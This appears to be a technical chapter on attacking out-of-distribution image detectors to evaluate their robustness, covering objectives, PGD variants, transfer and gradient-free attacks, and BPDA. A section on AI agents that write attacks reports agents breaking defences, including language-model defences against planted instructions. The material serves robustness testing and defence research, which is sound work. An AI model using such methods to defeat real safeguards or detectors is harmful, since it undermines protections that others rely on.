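PGD searches for inputs that increase whatever function the attacker chooses. Tramèr and colleagues say this function should be consistent, meaning that a higher value always gives a stronger attack. If an optimizer that always finds the highest value in the perturbation ball could still return a point that doesn't fool the detector, the function is not consistent, and more steps and restarts will not help.

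An attack that changes the classifier's label may not fool a detector. Suppose the detector uses MSP, the largest class probability, and the classifier gives a photograph of a dog the probabilities 0.90 for dog, 0.08 for cat and 0.02 for frog. An attacker who wants a false alarm has to lower the MSP. A standard classifier attack lowers the probability of the true class, and might end at 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The label is now wrong, but the MSP has risen from 0.90 to 0.98, so the picture looks more in-distribution to the detector. An attack on the score would push the probabilities toward something like 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, where the label may still be right.

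Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared attacks on the classifier with attacks on the detection score, using CIFAR-10. They tested two defences, OSAD (open-set adversarial defence) and their own, ATD. OSAD trains a classifier against attacks and adds denoising layers and an auto-encoder that reconstructs the clean image. Its developers had tested its detection by attacking the classifier.

| Defence | Target of the attack | Classification accuracy | Detection AUC |
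|---|---|---|---|
| OSAD | Classifier | 0.419 | 0.813 |
| OSAD | Detector | 0.777 | 0.544 |
| ATD | Classifier | 0.622 | 0.918 |
| ATD | Detector | 0.847 | 0.837 |

Each attack does much more damage to the part it targets. OSAD looks like a fairly robust detector when the classifier is attacked, but an attack on the detection score brings it close to guessing. The detector figures match the paper's results for perturbing only in-distribution images by 8/255, so this seems to be a test of false alarms. The paper generally attacks earlier defences such as OSAD with only 10 steps of PGD, compared with 100 for ATD, so OSAD's true worst case is probably below 0.544.

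The label is an even worse target for OOD images, because they have no true class whose probability the attack could lower. If the attacker uses the predicted class instead, an ordinary attack begins by reducing the confidence in that class. This lowers the MSP, but the attacker needs to raise it.

### Using logits when the probabilities saturate

A consistent objective may still be hard to climb. If the softmax has saturated, the score's gradient rounds to zero even though the logits still respond to the pixels. The remedy is to maximize another function that ranks all points in the same order as the score but does not saturate. For the probability $p_k$, the log-odds have both properties:

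$$\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = f_k - \log\sum_{l\neq k} e^{f_l}.$$

The left side always increases with $p_k$, so maximizing it is the same task as maximizing $p_k$. Differentiating the right side gives

$$\nabla f_k - \sum_{l\neq k} \frac{p_l}{1-p_k}\,\nabla f_l .$$

The weights $p_l/(1-p_k)$ add up to 1 however close $p_k$ is to 1, so the gradient does not shrink as the softmax saturates. The attacker has to compute these weights directly from the other classes' logits, because computing $1-p_k$ first would reintroduce the rounding error.

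The same trick works for a detector with an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, where $s = 1 - p_{K+1}$. The objective becomes $\log\sum_{k\le K} e^{f_k} - f_{K+1}$. If ten ordinary classes have logits of 0 and the extra class has a logit of 30, the true score is about $10^{-12}$, but calculating $1 - p_{K+1}$ in 32-bit arithmetic gives exactly 0. The logit objective is −27.7, and its gradient has an ordinary size.

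A simpler choice is the margin between the two largest logits, which also avoids saturation, but it is a poor substitute for MSP when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, if the largest logit is 5 above 999 equal logits, its class has a probability of only 0.13. If the largest logit is 3 above one other and far above the rest, the probability is 0.95. An attack that maximizes the margin would select the first point over the second, even though the second has a much higher MSP.

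### One run for each class

To keep PGD on the MSP from pursuing the wrong class, the attacker can run a separate attack for every class, with the log-odds of that class as the objective, and keep the highest MSP found. Nothing is lost by splitting the problem up, because

$$\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}\;\max_k\; p_k(x') \;=\; \max_k\;\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}\; p_k(x').$$

In the earlier example with classes A, B and C, the run for class B darkens the image from the first step and reaches a confidence of 0.997, whereas the attack on MSP itself stopped at 0.67.

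The drawback is the amount of computation. Five starts of 500 steps for each of 100 classes require 250,000 gradient computations per image. A faster version runs a few steps for every class and continues only with the most promising ones, but it may drop the right class too early.

The Mahalanobis score also splits by class. It is the largest of $K$ negative distances, so each run can pull the image's features towards one class mean. Separate runs cannot lower the score of an in-distribution image, because the attacker has to keep its features far from every class mean at the same time.

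Tramèr and colleagues found a related method effective against many defences that detect adversarial examples. The attacker picks a natural image from another class and perturbs the input until its features at some inner layer match those of the chosen image. Against an OOD detector, the attacker would choose an in-distribution image that the detector accepts. If the match is close enough, any continuous score computed from that layer onward will be nearly the same for both images. A partial match doesn't guarantee this, so the attacker still has to check the detector's score.

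### When the classifier has to be fooled as well

An attacker only has to raise the detection score to make the detector accept an OOD image. Some attackers also want the image to be assigned a particular class. In the mailbox example, the traffic-sign system had to accept the picture and classify it as a speed limit sign. Let $t$ be the class the attacker wants, and let $m(x') = f_t(x') - \max_{l\neq t} f_l(x')$ be its lead over the highest-scoring other class. The attack succeeds if $m(x') > 0$ and $s(x') \ge \tau$.

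An obvious objective is the sum of $m(x')$ and $s(x') - \tau$, but it isn't consistent. A point with a lead of 10 and a score 2 below the threshold has a sum of 8, and the detector flags it. A point with a lead of 1 and a score 1 above the threshold succeeds with a sum of only 2. The smaller of the two quantities is a better objective:

$$J(x') = \min\{\,m(x'),\ \lambda\,(s(x')-\tau)\,\},$$

where the positive constant $\lambda$ puts the two on a similar scale. If $J$ is positive, both conditions hold. In the example, $J$ is −2 for the first point and 1 for the second (with $\lambda = 1$).

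Carlini and Wagner, who broke ten detectors of adversarial examples in 2017, handled some of them by treating the detector as one more class of the classifier. An ordinary attack aimed at class $t$ then has to beat the detector too. Bryniarski and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, dealt with the case where the two aims pull in different directions. If $g_m$ and $g_s$ are the gradients of the lead and the score, the attack can follow

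$$g_m - \frac{g_m\cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\,g_s .$$

This direction is at right angles to $g_s$, so a small step along it raises the lead and leaves the score almost unchanged.

With MSP, raising $p_t$ far enough produces both the desired label and a high score, so the two aims do not conflict. An attacker should therefore add a second loss term only when the goal requires it. Tramèr and colleagues likewise advise against unnecessary loss terms.

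### Starting points and steps

Once the objective is right, the search can still begin in a flat region or step into one. Bitterwolf and colleagues wrote an attack for their MNIST detectors that addresses both problems, and Meinke and colleagues later reused its step rule with other starting points. Both attacks rely on the routine `climb`:

```
climb(start):
    x = start;  v = 0;  step = 0.1
    repeat 200 times:
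        v = 0.9 * v + gradient of the score at x
        y = x + step * sign(v), clipped to the perturbation ball
        if score(y) > score(x):
            x = y;  step = 1.1 * step
        else:
            step = step / 2        (and stay at x)
    return x

GOOD, for each MNIST image:
    Auto-PGD, 500 steps, from 5 random starts within 0.01 of the image
    climb(image with raised contrast):
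        a pixel above 1 - eps becomes 1
        any other pixel becomes max(0, pixel - eps)
    keep the highest score found

ProoD, for each image:
    Auto-PGD, 500 steps, from 5 random starts
    climb(image with lowered contrast):
        every pixel moves towards 0.5 by at most eps
    climb(uniform random point in the ball), 3 times
    climb(image + Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.0001), 3 times
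    keep the highest score found
```

(Momentum, the line that updates `v`, comes in several versions, and this is a common one. Both papers also ran attacks that start from other models' results or use no gradients.)

The test in the middle of `climb` does the backtracking. Suppose the input is a single pixel $t$ between 0 and 1, and the score is $\max(0,\, 1 - |t - 0.5|/0.4)$, which peaks at 0.5 and is zero below 0.1 and above 0.9. The search starts at 0.2, where the score is 0.25, with a step of 0.8. Plain PGD jumps to 1.0, where the score and the gradient are both zero, and stays there. With backtracking (and momentum left out for simplicity), the search goes as follows.

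| Position | Step tried | New position | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | return, halve the step |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | accept, enlarge the step |
| 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.15 | return, halve the step |
| 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.70 | return, halve the step |
| 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.975 | accept |

Backtracking helps only if the search starts where the score has a gradient to follow. Where the score is flat, each of the 200 rounds just halves the step. Backtracking also never accepts a lower score, so the search cannot pass through lower-scoring points to reach a higher maximum.

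Both papers use an initial step of 0.1, but with balls of different radii. On MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the step is a third of the radius. Meinke and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so the same step is ten times the radius and moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its allowed range. The step has to be halved four times before it is smaller than the radius. This is probably harmless, since backtracking undoes any step that doesn't improve the objective, but copying a step size from one dataset to another can change the attack.

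Auto-PGD instead starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the ball. At fixed checkpoints, if too few of the recent steps have raised the objective, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. Between checkpoints it may accept a lower score, so it can cross dips that stop `climb`. Its usual objectives concern the classifier's label, so both papers had to replace them with the confidence.

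### Which start reaches the hidden slope

Using a variety of starts makes sense because each fails in some cases. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose raised contrast because, in their experience, it was more likely to produce a gradient on MNIST. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, it turns pixels above 0.7 white and darkens the rest by 0.3, stopping at black. The result looks more like a handwritten digit, with bright strokes on a dark background, which may be why it works there.

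The toy detector from the previous section shows how much depends on luck. If every pixel is at least 0.01 away from mid-grey, the detector's score stays at 0.047 until the pixel shifts add up to more than 3, and it reaches 0.98 at the largest possible sum, 30.72.

| Start | Sum of pixel shifts | Highest score found |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0 | 0.047 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.0001 | within about 0.02 of 0 | 0.047 |
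| Uniform random point | within about 1 of 0 | 0.047 |
| Raised contrast (GOOD) | −30.72 | 0.047 |
| Lowered contrast (ProoD), 30% of pixels darker than mid-grey | about −12.3 | 0.047 |
| Lowered contrast (ProoD), 70% of pixels darker than mid-grey | about 12.3 | 0.98 |
| Every pixel raised by 0.01 | 30.72 | 0.98 |

The raised-contrast start moves the image as far as possible in the wrong direction. No pixel in this image is above 0.99, so the rule darkens all of them. Lowering the contrast brightens dark pixels and darkens bright ones, so it reaches the slope if at least about 55% of the pixels are darker than mid-grey. One step of `climb` from there completes the attack.

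If the hidden unit responded to an arbitrary pattern instead of overall brightness, these starts would all be unlikely to work. A random corner of the ball, where every pixel is shifted up or down by the full 0.01, is more likely to reach the slope than a uniform random point because its shifts are larger. The standard deviation of their sum is $0.01\sqrt{3072} = 0.55$. The slope is still 5.4 standard deviations away, so a random corner reaches it only about 3 times in 100 million.

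A white-box attacker can read the pattern from the weights instead of guessing it. The hidden unit's pre-activation is $r - 3$, where $r$ is the sum of the pixel shifts, and its gradient is 1 at every pixel, even where the unit is off. If PGD maximizes the pre-activation instead of the score, it moves away from the original image on the first step and reaches the brightest allowed image in five steps of 0.002. For an arbitrary pattern, the gradient of the pre-activation is that pattern, and the attack works just as well.

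This is harder in a real network, where hundreds of units may be off and switching on the wrong ones could lower the score. The attacker could use the weights from the last hidden layer to the logits to find which of that layer's units favour a given class, raise the pre-activations of those units first, and go back to raising the score once it has a gradient. If earlier layers are off too, the pre-activations may also be constant. But Tramèr and colleagues recommend this kind of adaptation, which targets the part that blocks an attack, and a list of standard starting points can't replace it.

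The defence's training procedure also suggests which starting points to avoid. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained ACET with an attack that starts at the unperturbed image, so a test attack with the same start begins where training was most likely to flatten the score.

### Keeping the worst result for every input

Different starting points and objectives succeed on different images, so the evaluator has to combine the results image by image. For each OOD input, the evaluator keeps the highest score that any attack found, then computes the AUC from those scores. Suppose three in-distribution inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the evaluator runs two attacks on OOD images C and D.

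| | Score of C | Score of D | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| Second attack | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1/2 |
| Highest score for each image | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The AUC under the stronger attack is 1/2, and averaging over the attacks also gives 1/2, even though both images can be made to score higher than every in-distribution input. A real attacker sees the scores and can choose the perturbation that works best on each image.

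The combined figure is still an upper bound on the worst-case AUC. Adding another attack can lower the bound or leave it unchanged, so a weak attack does no harm beyond using computing time. Published AUCs for the separate attacks are not enough to calculate the combined figure, because it depends on the scores of the individual images.

Computing time limits how much of this testing people do. Both GOOD and ProoD used at most 1,000 images from each OOD dataset. For their ImageNet experiments, Meinke and colleagues used 400 images and left out Auto-PGD because of a memory leak. A detector tested with fewer attacks will tend to look more robust, so it helps to check that every method in a comparison was tested with the same set.

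### Standard suites and hand-made attacks

All this takes time and judgement, and a ready-made suite would be more convenient. The best-known is Croce and Hein's AutoAttack. It combines two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Its settings are fixed, so anybody can run it and get comparable numbers. This prevents a common problem with home-made attacks, where people who want a defence to work also choose how to test it.

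Unmodified, AutoAttack has the wrong objective for OOD detectors. It is designed to change the classifier's label and measures success by the label, so it can repeat the mistake in the original evaluation of OSAD. One of its two losses is a ratio of logit differences, designed to avoid saturation, that needs at least three logits and is therefore undefined for a detector that outputs a single number. To use the suite on a detector, an evaluator has to keep the search methods and replace the objective.

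Even with the right objective, a suite of attacks can test only for weaknesses that its designers anticipated. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. They recommend starting with plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and adding complexity only when that fails, since it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed. Carlini and colleagues advise a defence's designers to ask which attacks could defeat it, and then show that every plausible one fails.

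An attack suite with a corrected objective is a sensible first screen, and if it breaks the detector, no better attack is needed. If the detector survives, that is only weak evidence of robustness until someone has looked for the reason it survived and tried an attack aimed at that reason.

### AI agents that write attacks

AI agents have begun to automate adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that such attacks "cannot be automated". *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model that can run code can break published defences of image classifiers without human help. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original value.

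Of the benchmark's 75 defences, 51 use code from real research projects and 24 are clean rewrites from a course on evaluating robustness. In the July 2025 version, an ensemble of agents broke 87% of the rewrites but only 37% of the research implementations. Claude Opus 4, the strongest single model mentioned in the paper's abstract, broke 79% and 30% respectively.

The first version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from March of that year, shows where the agents got stuck. They had to work through four tasks, and the best agent on research code, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far on the 51 implementations:

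| Task | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make the model differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Extend it to PGD | 11 |

Much of the difficulty came from ordinary software problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. The later failures involved gradients. In one case, the agent wrapped the part that had no derivative and invented a gradient for it, the sum of the input pixels. When a defence had masked gradients, so that PGD changed the input without making progress, the agent never found the right fix. Giving the agents the paper that described a known attack did not significantly improve their results.

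These figures are for models from 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now. *AutoAdvExBench* was still the usual reference in April 2026. That month, *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, listed the gap between textbook and real defence code as an open problem, citing the March 2025 figures as evidence.

Newer results come from attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents received more than 30 existing attack algorithms and a script to test new ones, and worked in a loop without human help. Their best algorithm had a 100% success rate against a language model trained to resist planted instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. Most of the progress came from recombining known attacks and tuning their settings, and the agents did much worse without the library of earlier methods. Known methods can still be enough, since Tramèr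 and colleagues used them to break the thirteen defences they studied. *AutoDojo* (2026) examined defences against malicious instructions hidden in the data that an AI agent reads. Five of them had withstood a fixed set of attacks, but four of those failed when the attacks adapted automatically.

The 2020 conclusion still seems right about fixed routines such as AutoAttack. But an agent that reads the code, guesses why an attack failed and tries something else does what Tramèr and colleagues said a person had to do, though agents did this unreliably in 2025. *Claudini* proposes making this kind of automated search the minimum standard for evaluating defences.

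Such agents should be suited to attacking OOD detectors, because a program can immediately check whether an image lies in the perturbation ball and what score the detector gives it. But none of these three benchmarks and experiments measures detection scores. *AutoAdvExBench* rewards an agent for reducing classification accuracy, so anyone adapting it to detectors would first have to change the target to the detection score.

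## Transfer attacks and attacks that use no gradients

An attacker who gets no help from a detector's gradients can use another model's gradients or a method that needs none. A transfer attack uses a second model, the surrogate, to create inputs and then tries them on the target. Random search needs only the target's scores, which it compares before and after each change to the input.

### Why an input found on one model works on another

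Networks that learn similar tasks from similar data tend to respond to similar patterns, and even a loose resemblance can be enough for an attack. Let $g_S$ be the gradient of the surrogate's score and $g_T$ that of the target's. A one-step attack on the surrogate shifts each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $g_S$. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the target's score changes by about

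$$\varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{S,i})\, g_{T,i} = (2a-1)\;\varepsilon \sum_i |g_{T,i}|,$$

where $a$ is the share of the target's total gradient, in absolute value, that falls on pixels where the two signs agree. A direct one-step attack on the target has $a = 1$. A surrogate with $a = 0.6$ achieves a fifth of its effect, while a random pattern has $a$ close to 0.5 and achieves almost nothing.

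The formula predicts no change where the target's gradient is zero, but a transferred input can lie far enough from the original image to be outside the flat region. In the toy detector from the earlier sections, the score starts to rise only when the pixel shifts add up to more than 3. Suppose an attack on a surrogate shifts every pixel by the full 0.01 and happens to brighten a certain share of them.

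| Share of pixels brightened | Sum of pixel shifts | Score of the transferred image | Score after PGD from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 55% | 3.1 | 0.048 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 6.1 | 0.098 | 0.98 |
| 75% | 15.4 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

In-distribution images score between 0.6 and 0.95 in this example. An evaluator who scores only the transferred images would report an AUC of 1 in every row. Running PGD on the target, starting from those images, gives an AUC of 0 in every row except the first.

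Scoring the transferred image unchanged shows what an attacker without access to the target could do. Starting a white-box attack from that image helps search the perturbation ball more thoroughly. For this second use, the surrogate only has to produce an image where the target has a usable gradient.

### What makes attacks transfer between detectors

Much of the recent work on this question concerns detectors of AI-generated images. Attacking them is similar to attacking OOD detectors, because in both cases the attacker alters an image so that the detector misclassifies it.

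*RAID* (2025), a benchmark for such detectors, took the images that fooled each of seven detectors and tested them on the other six. Attacks transferred mostly between detectors from the same architecture family. Between detectors built on CLIP, they succeeded at least 77.6% of the time. The benchmark also includes attacks made jointly against every model except the target, which suits an attacker who does not know which surrogate resembles the target.

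Architecture does not fully explain why attacks transfer. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) examines detectors that judge an image by how well a generative model can reconstruct it. It separates the effects of training data and detection method, and finds that the detectors are still highly vulnerable when the attacker knows neither. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tests detectors that use the autoencoders (the parts that compress and restore images) of three image generators. It finds that an attack on any one autoencoder also works against detectors that use the other two. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (September 2026) compares three possible causes on a larger scale: shared architecture, similar training data, and weaknesses common to all deepfake detectors.

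These results suggest testing an OOD detector with several surrogates, including some with the target's architecture and training data. At least one should be trained by a method that leaves its gradients usable, since a surrogate with the same gradient masking as the target may be just as hard to attack.

### Outlier exposure and its close relative

Bitterwolf and colleagues used transfer to find starting points. For each model in their comparison, they ran the backtracking attack `climb` from the best point that their attacks had found on each of the other models. If they included all 13 models in their results, this added 12 starts of 200 steps per image, about as much computation as their five 500-step runs of Auto-PGD.

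The extra starts mattered most for the detector CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation). CEDA is outlier exposure with a different loss on the auxiliary images, the logarithm of the largest probability. Both losses are lowest when all the probabilities are equal, and Bitterwolf and colleagues say that the difference is typically minor in practice. Yet when they left out the transfer attacks, CEDA looked much more robust, and they were surprised that outlier exposure did not.

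They give no figures for that difference, but their final results include the transfer attacks. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 0.01$:

| OOD images | Clean AUC, CEDA (%) | Clean AUC, outlier exposure (%) | Adversarial AUC, CEDA (%) | Adversarial AUC, outlier exposure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 91.8 | 92.4 | 31.9 | 11.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.9 | 97.6 | 25.7 | 3.7 |
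| LSUN (classrooms) | 98.9 | 98.9 | 53.9 | 20.0 |

The finding is direct evidence of masking, because CEDA's perturbation balls contained high-scoring points that the ordinary attacks missed. It also shows that a detector's clean AUC and the general idea behind its training are not enough to judge how hard it is to attack, since the two methods are nearly alike in both.

It does not explain why CEDA was the one affected. The reason may lie in the losses. For outlier exposure, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - 1/K$, which shrinks to zero as the probabilities become equal. For CEDA, the derivative with respect to the largest logit is $1 - p_k$, which is still about 0.9 when ten classes are almost equally probable. CEDA's training therefore keeps pushing strongly against even slight confidence, which may favour networks whose output is exactly constant.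 This is only a guess, and on MNIST the two methods also differed in the weight on the auxiliary images, which was 1.0 for CEDA and 0.3 for outlier exposure.

It is also unclear how much of CEDA's remaining advantage is real. Its adversarial AUC of 25.7%, against 3.7%, could mean that CEDA is somewhat more robust, or that the transferred starting points got past only part of the masking. Neither method has a useful proven bound that could settle this.

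### What a successful or failed transfer attack proves

A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, including copying the transferred image. So if a transferred image lies in the perturbation ball and scores higher than the best point the white-box attack found, that attack missed the highest-scoring point in the ball, whatever the two models are. The cause might be gradient masking, too few steps or the wrong objective.

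This comparison also has to be made image by image, because a transfer attack may be the stronger one on a tenth of the images and still leave the detector with a much higher AUC overall.

A failed transfer attack proves much less than a successful one. The surrogate may rely on different patterns from the target, or the attack on the surrogate may have been poor. A well-designed white-box attack usually beats a transfer attack, but even a badly flawed one can beat a poor transfer attack.

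Azizmalayeri and colleagues, for example, attacked seven other detectors and tested ATD on the resulting images. They described this test as a possible check for obfuscated gradients. They used a single gradient step because single-step attacks transfer better than attacks with many steps. ATD's clean AUC on CIFAR-10 is 0.943, and the table gives its AUC under several of the attacks at $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

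| Model the attack used | In-distribution images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer with Mahalanobis score | 0.927 | 0.940 | 0.925 |
| OSAD | 0.907 | 0.927 | 0.895 |
| HAT, a robustly trained classifier | 0.894 | 0.914 | 0.865 |
| ATD itself, 100 steps of PGD | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

None of the seven surrogates brought the AUC below 0.865. The most effective was HAT. ATD's own feature extractor was trained by the HAT method, so the best surrogate was again closely related to the target. Even so, attacks transferred from HAT lowered the AUC less than a third as much as the direct attack did.

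Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that ATD is sufficiently robust to transferred attacks, which is fair for an attacker who has only these surrogates and a single step. But the test is a weak check on the direct attack. ATD scored 0.865 on the transferred images and 0.693 under the direct attack. The transferred images would have exposed a direct attack that had stalled at 0.90, but if the true worst case were 0.50, they could not have shown that the direct attack fell well short of it. Running PGD on ATD starting from the transferred images would have been a harder test.

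The same applies to *HALO*, which lists resistance to transferred attacks among its detector's strengths. That resistance is useful against an attacker without access to the model, but it is little evidence of how the detector performs in the worst case.

### Square Attack, step by step

Random search does not need a surrogate. The best-known version for images is Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed to fool classifiers. To use it on a detector, one replaces the classifier's loss with the detection score:

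```
x = original image with vertical stripes, one pixel wide:
    each stripe, in each colour channel, shifts by +eps or -eps at random
clip x to the perturbation ball
best = score(x)

repeat N times:
    h = side length of the square at this stage
    choose a random h-by-h square of the image
    y = x
    for each colour channel:
        add +2*eps or -2*eps, at random, to the whole square in y
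    clip y to the perturbation ball
    if score(y) > best:
        x = y;  best = score(y)

return x
```

Clipping keeps the perturbation within the ball after a change of $2\varepsilon$. A pixel at $-\varepsilon$ moves to $+\varepsilon$, and a pixel already at $+\varepsilon$ stays there. Every pixel is therefore always at one of its two limits, except for pixels close to pure black or white. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this design because successful perturbations usually have that form.

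The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so the early ones make coarse changes and the later ones refine them. Each square first covers a share $p$ of the image. In a run of 10,000 iterations, this share halves after iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. For a CIFAR-10 image and $p = 5\%$, the squares start at 7 by 7 pixels and shrink to single pixels after 2,000 iterations.

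Square-shaped changes work well against convolutional networks, whose filters process small square patches. On a standard ImageNet classifier, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares, and 401 when the changed pixels were scattered over the image and each got its own random sign.

Since the method only compares scores, a misleading gradient cannot send it the wrong way. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on logit squeezing, a defence for classifiers that masks gradients, on MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.3$:

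| Attack | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| PGD, one start | 70.6 |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 5.0 |
| Bandits, which estimates gradients from queries | 37.3 |
| Square Attack, one run | 2.6 |

Bandits does not need access to the model's gradients either, but it estimates them from small differences in the output, so masking can mislead it as well. To be a good check on PGD, a black-box attack should therefore also avoid relying on local slopes.

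The evaluation of ProoD used Square Attack with 5,000 queries and PGD variants, all aimed at the final detection score. On OOD images, though, random search has a problem that it did not have with logit squeezing.

### Why random search stalls on a flat score

Square Attack keeps a change only if the score strictly rises. Where the score is exactly flat, the attack therefore rejects every square that stays within the flat region. Each new attempt starts from the same striped image, so small changes never add up to a large one.

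Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant of their method, run for long enough on a smooth function without pixel limits, reaches points where the gradient is arbitrarily small. A starting point in a flat region already meets this condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the search will leave the region.

The attack's success on the toy detector depends on what the hidden unit responds to. If it responds to overall brightness, the stripes help a lot. A 32-by-32 colour image has 96 independent stripes, each shifting 32 pixel values together, so the standard deviation of the total shift is $0.01 \cdot 32 \cdot \sqrt{96} = 3.1$. The slope begins at 3, and about 18% of striped starts reach it, compared with 3 in $10^{21}$ uniform random starts. If the attack is run ten times with fresh stripes, the chance that at least one run starts on the slope is about 86%. From there, squares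 that brighten the image raise the score, and the search keeps them.

If the unit responds to an arbitrary pattern of lighter and darker pixels, the stripes are no more likely to reach the slope than any other random corner of the ball, which does so about 3 times in 100 million. A single square changes too few pixels to cover the remaining distance.

Accepting changes that leave the score equal would let the search move through the flat region. With the arbitrary pattern, this would hardly help, because each point it reached would be little more likely to be on the slope than a random corner. Even 5,000 independent random corners would have only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of including one on the slope.

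Rounding can also leave a score constant while the logits are still changing, so Square Attack needs the same logit objective as PGD on a saturated detector.

### Choosing the worst of 75 corrupted copies

The simplest gradient-free attack corrupts each OOD image in many ways and keeps the copy that the detector scores highest. Chen and colleagues tested this with 75 copies of each image, made with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The attacker needs only the detector's output for each copy.

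Such an attack makes each copy regardless of whether earlier ones raised the score, so it cannot stall, but it also cannot improve on a copy that partly succeeded. The false positive rates below are for this attack, 40 steps of PGD, and a combined attack that corrupts the image first and then runs PGD.

| Detector | In-distribution data | Worst of 75 copies (%) | PGD (%) | Corruption, then PGD (%) |
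|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | CIFAR-10 | 66.93 | 74.45 | 96.88 |
| ATOM | CIFAR-10 | 25.26 | 20.55 | 38.89 |
| ACET | CIFAR-100 | 99.53 | 76.27 | 99.71 |
| ATOM | CIFAR-100 | 93.15 | 38.72 | 93.44 |

On CIFAR-100, trying 75 ready-made corruptions did far more damage to ATOM than 40 steps of PGD. A strong blur or fog can change pixels by much more than 8/255, so many of the corrupted images lie outside the ball that PGD had to search. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that PGD was weak, and the corruption results don't bound the worst-case AUC or FPR within that ball.

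An evaluator can make the comparison fair by clipping each corrupted copy to the perturbation ball before scoring it. If a clipped copy then beats PGD, PGD has missed a stronger perturbation inside the ball. The 75 clipped copies would also be useful starting points for PGD, since they change the image in coherent patterns that uniform noise almost never produces.

### Which attack gets past which obstacle

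No single attack deals with every cause of failure, and one detector can have several causes. The table includes the white-box remedies from the previous section.

| What stops ordinary PGD | Attack that can get past it | When that attack may fail too |
|---|---|---|
| The attack changes the label instead of the detection score | PGD on the detection score | Any of the causes below is also present |
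| The softmax saturates and the gradient rounds to zero | PGD on logits or log-odds | A layer has switched off, so the logits are constant as well |
| PGD raises the confidence in an unhelpful class | A separate run for each class | There are too many classes to try them all |
| A step carries the image into a flat region | Backtracking with smaller steps | The starting point is already flat |
| The starting point is flat, but there is a slope elsewhere in the ball | PGD from other models' best points, or on the pre-activations of the switched-off units | The surrogates share no weakness with the target, or earlier layers are off too |
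| The gradient is not zero but points the wrong way, or the score has many small peaks | Square Attack, or PGD from transferred inputs | The search runs out of queries, or the new starts lead to other small peaks |
| The score changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere | Square Attack, or transferred inputs as they are | The steps are too far apart for a single square to reach the next one |
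| The score is flat over the whole ball | None, because no point in the ball scores higher | Not applicable; only a proven bound can confirm this case |

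## Detectors with random or non-differentiable scores

A post-hoc detector uses an already trained classifier without changing its weights. Many such detectors contain a step that ordinary backpropagation handles badly. ReAct clips large activations at a ceiling, and ASH sets some activations to zero. KNN measures the distance from an image's features to their k-th nearest neighbour in the training data. Other detectors add random noise to the image. None of these steps stops a white-box attacker, but the attack may need to be adapted to each one.

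Sorting usually leaves a usable gradient. The median of 25 numbers is the middle one, so its gradient is the gradient of that number (except at ties). The same holds for the k-th smallest distance. Clipping is a bigger obstacle because the gradient is exactly zero above the ceiling. Rounding a number or taking its sign gives a zero gradient almost everywhere, and random noise changes the gradient each time it is computed.

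### A smooth stand-in on the backward pass

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from Athalye and colleagues, deals with steps whose derivative is missing or useless. Backpropagation first runs the network forward to get the score, then works back from the score to the pixels, multiplying derivatives along the way. BPDA changes only the second part:

1. Run the detector forward exactly as it is, including the awkward step $q$.
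2. On the way back, replace the derivative of $q$ by that of a smooth function that resembles $q$.
3. Take a PGD step with the resulting gradient, and judge the new image by the true score.

If $q$ changes its input only slightly, as a denoiser does, the identity function can stand in for it. For a score $f(q(x))$, the attacker then uses the gradient of $f$ at $q(x)$.

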